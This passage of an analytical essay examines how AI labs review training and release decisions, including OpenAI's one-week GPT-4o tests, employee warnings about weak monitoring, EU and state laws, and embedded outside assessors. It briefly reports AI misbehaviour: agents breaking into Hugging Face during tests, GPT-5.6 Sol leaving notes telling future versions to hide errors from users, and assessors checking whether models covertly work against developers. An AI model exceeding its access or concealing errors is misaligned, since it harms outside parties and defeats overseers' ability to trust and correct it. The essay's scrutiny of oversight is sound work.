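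Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She was probably referring to the Deployment Safety Board.

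Murati gave this first-hand account under oath, but she was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company. A grudge seems a less likely explanation, because she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The jury rejected Musk's case, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not show whether jurors believed Murati on this point.

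Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, defended the company in 2024. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that they cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman. That conclusion does not rule out that Altman sometimes gave colleagues wrong information, and the review took place two years before Murati testified.

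### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, gave OpenAI its first big opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework, then in its 2023 version.

The company's leaders had already chosen the May launch date, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Three unnamed people said some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The company invited employees to a party to celebrate the model before testing began. Testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff.

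OpenAI disputed few of these facts. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied the company had cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

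The team had also spent several weeks rehearsing and paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in different cities ready as soon as the model was. In April, the representative had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Having an older version ready was a good idea, because leaders find it easier to reject a model when they can release another one on the same day. But the plan depended on testers finding a clear problem within the week. A confusing result that would take a month to investigate might not have seemed alarming enough to justify using the older version, and the launch date would have given everyone a reason to treat the result as a pass.

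The preparedness team also warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that the schedule would leave it little time to analyse the test results. The group had to judge whether the evidence was good enough, which is harder to speed up than running the tests.

Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it may have deserved to, but they complained that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, had already described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who co-led a team on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

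The case also has some bearing on training, because OpenAI had promised in the same framework to test its models at every doubling of effective compute during a run. If it had done so with GPT-4o, a week of testing for the finished model would be less worrying, because testers would have needed to examine only the most recent changes. They had tested at least one earlier version, but nobody seems to have reported whether they tested at each doubling.

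### From months to days

By April 2025, short tests seemed to have become normal at OpenAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cites a Financial Times report that the company was giving evaluators only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its most powerful models. GPT-4 was tested for six months. One current tester called the new approach reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

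OpenAI cited its automated tools and its testing of nearly finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, did not dispute that reviews had become shorter. Shorter reviews are hard to reconcile with Held's promise, unless automation let evaluators do more in less time.

The short tests may not have broken any rule. OpenAI had promised certain kinds of tests, and frequent tests during training, but it does not appear to have promised a minimum number of days of testing before release. The decline in care that the Financial Times' sources described could therefore happen while the company complied with its framework.

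The six months spent testing GPT-4 are also a questionable standard. GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, and OpenAI has since automated many of its tests. Microsoft had reportedly given GPT-4 to users in India in 2022, quite possibly during those six months. A long testing period does little to protect the public if a business partner is already using the model in a product.

### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

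In the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives with concerns that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

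The reporters saw some of the messages, so there is strong evidence that employees gave a warning. The claim that OpenAI did nothing afterwards relies more on the employees' own account. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in software used for day-to-day safety, and that executives had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took reports of security problems seriously, had internal channels for them and had slowed some development. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. In the reply that Frenkel and colleagues quoted, he did not specifically deny what the executives had reportedly written.

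It is not clear that anyone broke a written rule. The 2025 framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber abilities before staff used it on a large scale, but OpenAI did not make clear whether a large evaluation counted as large-scale use. The emails were about testing before release, and the executives reportedly gave the release date as the reason to continue.

The warning looks especially good in hindsight because employees of a large company raise many concerns, and reporters are more likely to hear about those that come true. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. But in August OpenAI introduced alerts and rules for pausing work when its monitors found something serious, which suggests that improvements were possible and that the employees had identified a weakness.

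Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) gives some independent support to their account. Five people told the agency that staff had raised security concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some had concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main fear was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain information about OpenAI's technology. These concerns matter for training decisions because several scaling policies require a company to have adequate security before it continues to develop a dangerous model.

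Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Unlike the two employees, the researchers spoke on the record, but their complaint was about OpenAI's general security, not a particular model.

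### Robinson's account of launch-to-launch work

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and argued in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that the company's whole way of working made careful reviews difficult. He wrote that OpenAI failed to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

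Robinson wrote, in passages quoted by Zvi, that in three and a half years at OpenAI he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He is therefore partly criticizing a system he helped build. He hired a public relations firm before speaking out but said the decision was his own, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Hiring the firm is not a good reason to doubt his description of the work.

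He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, learning how it fails and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which become less acceptable as models grow more capable. He wanted to replace it with the redundancy and slow planning used at nuclear power plants and busy airports. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

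People associated with OpenAI disagreed about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to popularise it. He still thought developers should learn from experience when they could not learn any other way, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws when doing so taught them nothing new. An OpenAI employee known online as roon called the practice a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment.

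That is a reasonable defence of releasing GPT-3 or GPT-4 gradually. It is less convincing for models that can break into other companies' computers during a test, because they can harm people outside OpenAI before it has learned the lesson or decided whether to release them. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, accepted Robinson's central point. He wrote that practices that had worked a year earlier for less capable models could no longer prevent serious incidents.

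OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The pauses of summer and September support this, though both followed incidents. Robinson claimed that staff who move straight from one launch to the next have no time to improve the process, but he did not accuse the company of skipping a particular review. He had considered staying to push for change but thought the pace made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

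### How schedules and rules weaken a review

Once a company sets a launch date, it launches on time unless a reviewer can show a good enough reason to stop, instead of waiting until the tests are finished. An unfinished test rarely seems like a good enough reason. Leaders can still resist this pressure, as Amodei did when he delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

The date a cluster becomes free could have the same effect on a training decision. In the earlier invented example of a cluster that costs $4.8 million a day, granting a reviewer two more weeks would leave $67 million of computing idle unless the company had other work ready. People would also have hired staff, prepared data and turned down other projects to start on time. No known report describes this happening before a training run, but the incentive is much the same.

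Reviewers are in a weaker position when they report to the people who want to proceed. When GPT-4o launched, the Safety Advisory Group sent its recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his team could then decide whether to release the model, though the board could reverse their decision, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The leaders who received the group's advice had also set the launch date. In 2026, the two employees likewise took their concerns to executives who wanted to release the models on time.

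Giving employees another route to the board helps only if directors act on what they hear. According to Reuters, staff had raised security concerns with both OpenAI's directors and its executives, and some still thought that competition mattered more to management. A director may also struggle to judge a technical warning that the company's executives dispute.

Unclear rules about what needs approval can also let a manager avoid the reviewers by deciding that a review does not apply. Microsoft may have considered its Indian trial too limited to count as a deployment. If Murati's account is accurate, Altman told her that lawyers had found a model exempt from review. One safeguard would be to let the review body decide which models it needs to see, and to require its written confirmation before anyone treats a model as exempt.

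Similar disagreements can easily arise over training decisions. Engineers may describe a new RL run as a continuation of an earlier one, or a large experiment as preparation for the real run. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development decisions and also interprets the policy.

Companies can also change a rule shortly before it would apply. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level about two months before it released Claude Opus 4. In April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new framework that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was signalling nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

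A company may change a rule late in good faith. Staff often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to use it, and a company should not keep a bad test just because it promised to run it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or because the change was convenient. A company could reduce suspicion by applying each weaker rule only to models whose training had not yet begun.

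### Other explanations for short or missing reviews

Testing can become faster without becoming worse. A hypothetical full review might once have taken 60 days: 20 to run standard tests, 25 for experts to look for dangerous abilities, and 15 to interpret the results and decide what to do. Automation might cut the standard tests to one day. If the experts did most of their work on an earlier checkpoint, they might need only five days with the final model. The review would then take 21 days after training, with no loss of quality in principle.

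To finish in a week, the company would also have to cut the time for interpretation from 15 days to one. Automation helps less with this part, because people have to decide whether a strange result matters and whether to order more tests. It therefore matters which work OpenAI shortened in its reviews, but neither its 2025 reply nor the testers' complaints included enough detail to tell.

Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time if later training changes the model little, and it can reveal a problem while the company can still alter the run. But further RL can change a model's behaviour considerably, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. Staff therefore need to repeat at least the most important tests on the final weights. If the results differ greatly, they should not rely on any of the earlier ones.

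A late or missing safety report is weaker evidence of a skipped review than it may seem. Staff might finish their tests before launch and then take weeks to write them up, remove sensitive details and get permission to publish. For example, xAI broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card, but the missing card did not show that nobody had tested the model. A report published on launch day also does not show that reviewers had time to consider the results, since staff may have written it during testing.

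## What can outsiders see, require or block?

Governments can require frontier developers to report some planned models and to explain how they manage the risks. No authority in the European Union or the United States appears to have the power to approve or refuse a large training run before it begins. Since October 2026, a few outside assessors have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They see much more than the public but are not known to have a say in whether a run starts.

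### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan their computing before a run, so the duty to notify can arise before training starts. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run.

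A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about three days and perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a six-week run. If managers approved that run on 1 March for a start in April, they would already know that the model would pass the threshold, so the company would have to notify the Commission by 15 March. It would not have to wait for an answer before starting training.

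The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, data, training method and computation, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must have a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of time or computation. They promise to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. The full report on a model's risks is due only when the model goes on the market.

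This gives the Commission early warning of a large model but little evidence about whether training it is safe. The AI Act also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that planned to use a model only internally could argue that most of these duties did not apply.

### State laws and the lapsed federal rule

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and RL. The invented cluster would pass that threshold after about 29 days. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties.

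These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Developers do not have to announce a training run, but they must report a critical safety incident, even one involving an unreleased model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

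Because a company must follow its own framework, California could in principle punish it for breaking its own rules about training. But the company decides what goes in the framework. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, which equals about five hours' use of a cluster that costs $4.8 million a day.

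New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Large developers must also register with the state. Officials can therefore see which companies are building frontier models, but registration is not approval of any particular run.

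The United States briefly required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs, though they did not need permission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered current or planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have covered training planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made its proposal final.

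### Whether an authority can stop a run

None of these laws lets an official stop a run from starting. The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also call for measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission might try to use these powers against a model still in training, but they are mainly designed for models already on the market, and their use during training is untested.

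A judge could also conceivably order a company to stop training. Plaintiffs would first have to persuade the judge that the company had broken the law or was about to, and they would need to know about the run in time. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt AI development, according to a headline in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

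On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government could criticise a company that ignored it but could not use it to block a run.

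### What outside assessors may see

OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. In principle, the assessors can examine checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers, but each has a much narrower assignment. Zvi describes these assignments and quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI | Main access |
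|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including problems its own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
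| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can study the reasoning and rewards recorded during RL runs and question intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. As one reason to examine training, the article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its own training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

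OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not simply because it is unflattering. The same limit applies to redactions, which can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. Transluce has stricter terms and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

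Findings from outside assessments may also be published late. In September, OpenAI published principles for these assessments that included time for a company to fix problems before the public hears of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own rules, since readers could not use that finding to attack anything.

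Anthropic gave METR broader access in October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

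METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The restriction on architecture matters most for training decisions, because METR may struggle to judge Anthropic's reviews of new algorithmic advances without knowing how the model is designed.

### Whether assessors have a say before a run

None of the published terms gives an assessor a vote, a veto or a right to review a plan before training begins. METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns a run that already exists. Goodfire's researchers could influence a run in progress by finding a fault while there is still time to correct it, but OpenAI's staff would decide what to do about it. Transluce hopes to do a second assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions about release rather than decisions to start training.

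Assessors could still affect a later run. If METR showed that OpenAI's monitors had missed a kind of misbehaviour, a team would find it harder to rely on those monitors in its next safety case. OpenAI could also ignore the finding, but that would do some damage to its reputation if METR published it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access is comparable, but METR can only publish its findings, while bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic also invited METR in, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

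### Whether OpenAI kept its promise on access

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

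This could deter the people whose evidence matters most. An employee who thought a run should not have started would have to notify the company before explaining why. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn all regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those conversations were happening at all.

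Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and has set different terms for each group. It notes that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Longer placements should help, but six people will still have trouble checking the records of a large RL run by hand.

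OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Given these points, the programme is a reasonable pilot, but it does not give assessors employee-like access. Zvi points out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the gap most relevant to training decisions.

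### Advance notice and approval by a regulator

Researchers have proposed stronger public controls for several years. Belfield, in the paper cited earlier on how governments learn of new models, suggested risk assessments and pre-approval for runs above a computing threshold, along with reports on how data centres are used. A developer would submit its plan and wait for a regulator's decision. Data-centre operators would report large jobs separately, so officials could notice a run that no developer had submitted.

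Like the company's own reviewers, the regulator could not test a model that did not exist yet. Before training, it could more easily check whether the cluster is secure, whether the previous model misbehaved, when staff will test checkpoints, and who can stop the run. It could also approve a run in stages.

However, a rule based on training computation could miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. They expect any threshold based on a model's characteristics to become outdated quickly, and they doubt that a regulator could easily update it. They would instead regulate large developers as companies, as the law already does in finance and insurance.

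Their approach would suit RL well, because officials could examine how a company approves all its training, however little computation a particular run adds. Officials would still need a way to choose which runs to examine closely, and computation remains an easy first filter, as Koessler and colleagues argued.

### Amodei's proposed power to block training

Anthropic's proposals have moved towards control over training. Its June 2026 framework for policymakers proposed that frontier developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei argued at the time that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

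His essay of 30 November, which also announced Anthropic's six-week delay, set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News gives the fullest summary of them:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved third party would test models and audit companies. Authorities could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
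- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

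The second and fifth principles would give officials a power they now lack. It is unclear from the summaries whether a company would need approval for every large run or could start unless an authority objected. An understaffed agency could delay the entire industry if it had to approve every run, but would let most runs through if it had to object to stop them.

Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations. Zvi agrees on both points, but asks who would judge whether a company's risk assessments are good enough.

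### OpenAI's thresholds and the use of perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a threshold. According to Infocom, the first threshold would mainly concern whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

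OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. The formula is:

P = eᴸ

Here P is perplexity, L is the average loss per piece of text, and e is about 2.718. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.40 to about 4.1.

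This measure is useful for a training gate because developers can forecast loss before a run. A company could estimate which threshold its planned model would cross and prepare the safeguards before training it.

Values from different companies are hard to compare, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 350. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 pieces and the other's splits it into 200, the losses per piece are 1.40 and 1.75. The perplexities are then about 4.1 and 5.8, even though neither model is better. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on an agreed text, but they would have to keep that text out of every model's training data.

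Pachocki also conceded that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An RL run could therefore make a model much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold, and the other evaluations would have to detect the improvement. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

### Objections from both directions

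Some critics fear that regulation would entrench the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that if only the richest companies can afford to follow the rules, they will be able to shape those rules and keep others out. He also asks who would restrain the officials in charge of a kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A high compute threshold would partly address the concern about entrenchment, because small startups do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, but it would not help a company trying to become a frontier developer.

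Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They worry that judging models case by case could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a serious problem for approval before training, when the evidence is weakest. A regulator could reduce the problem by refusing any run whose developer cannot make a convincing case for safety, but it would then have to withstand heavy pressure from companies and politicians.

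The usual argument against acting alone is foreign competition. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies trained two major new models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days for each would add up to four to six months a year. The lead would shrink by less than that, because research would continue, though without the newest model, but the loss could still be considerable. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China in other ways, such as controls on chips.

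Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

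The temporary pause would be easier to apply to training than the permanent ban. To enforce the ban before a run, officials would have to predict whether the finished model would surpass people, which no one can do reliably. A pause would need only a definition of advanced development, though companies would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the prospects for some of these ideas. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the institute LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says its lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic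 to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
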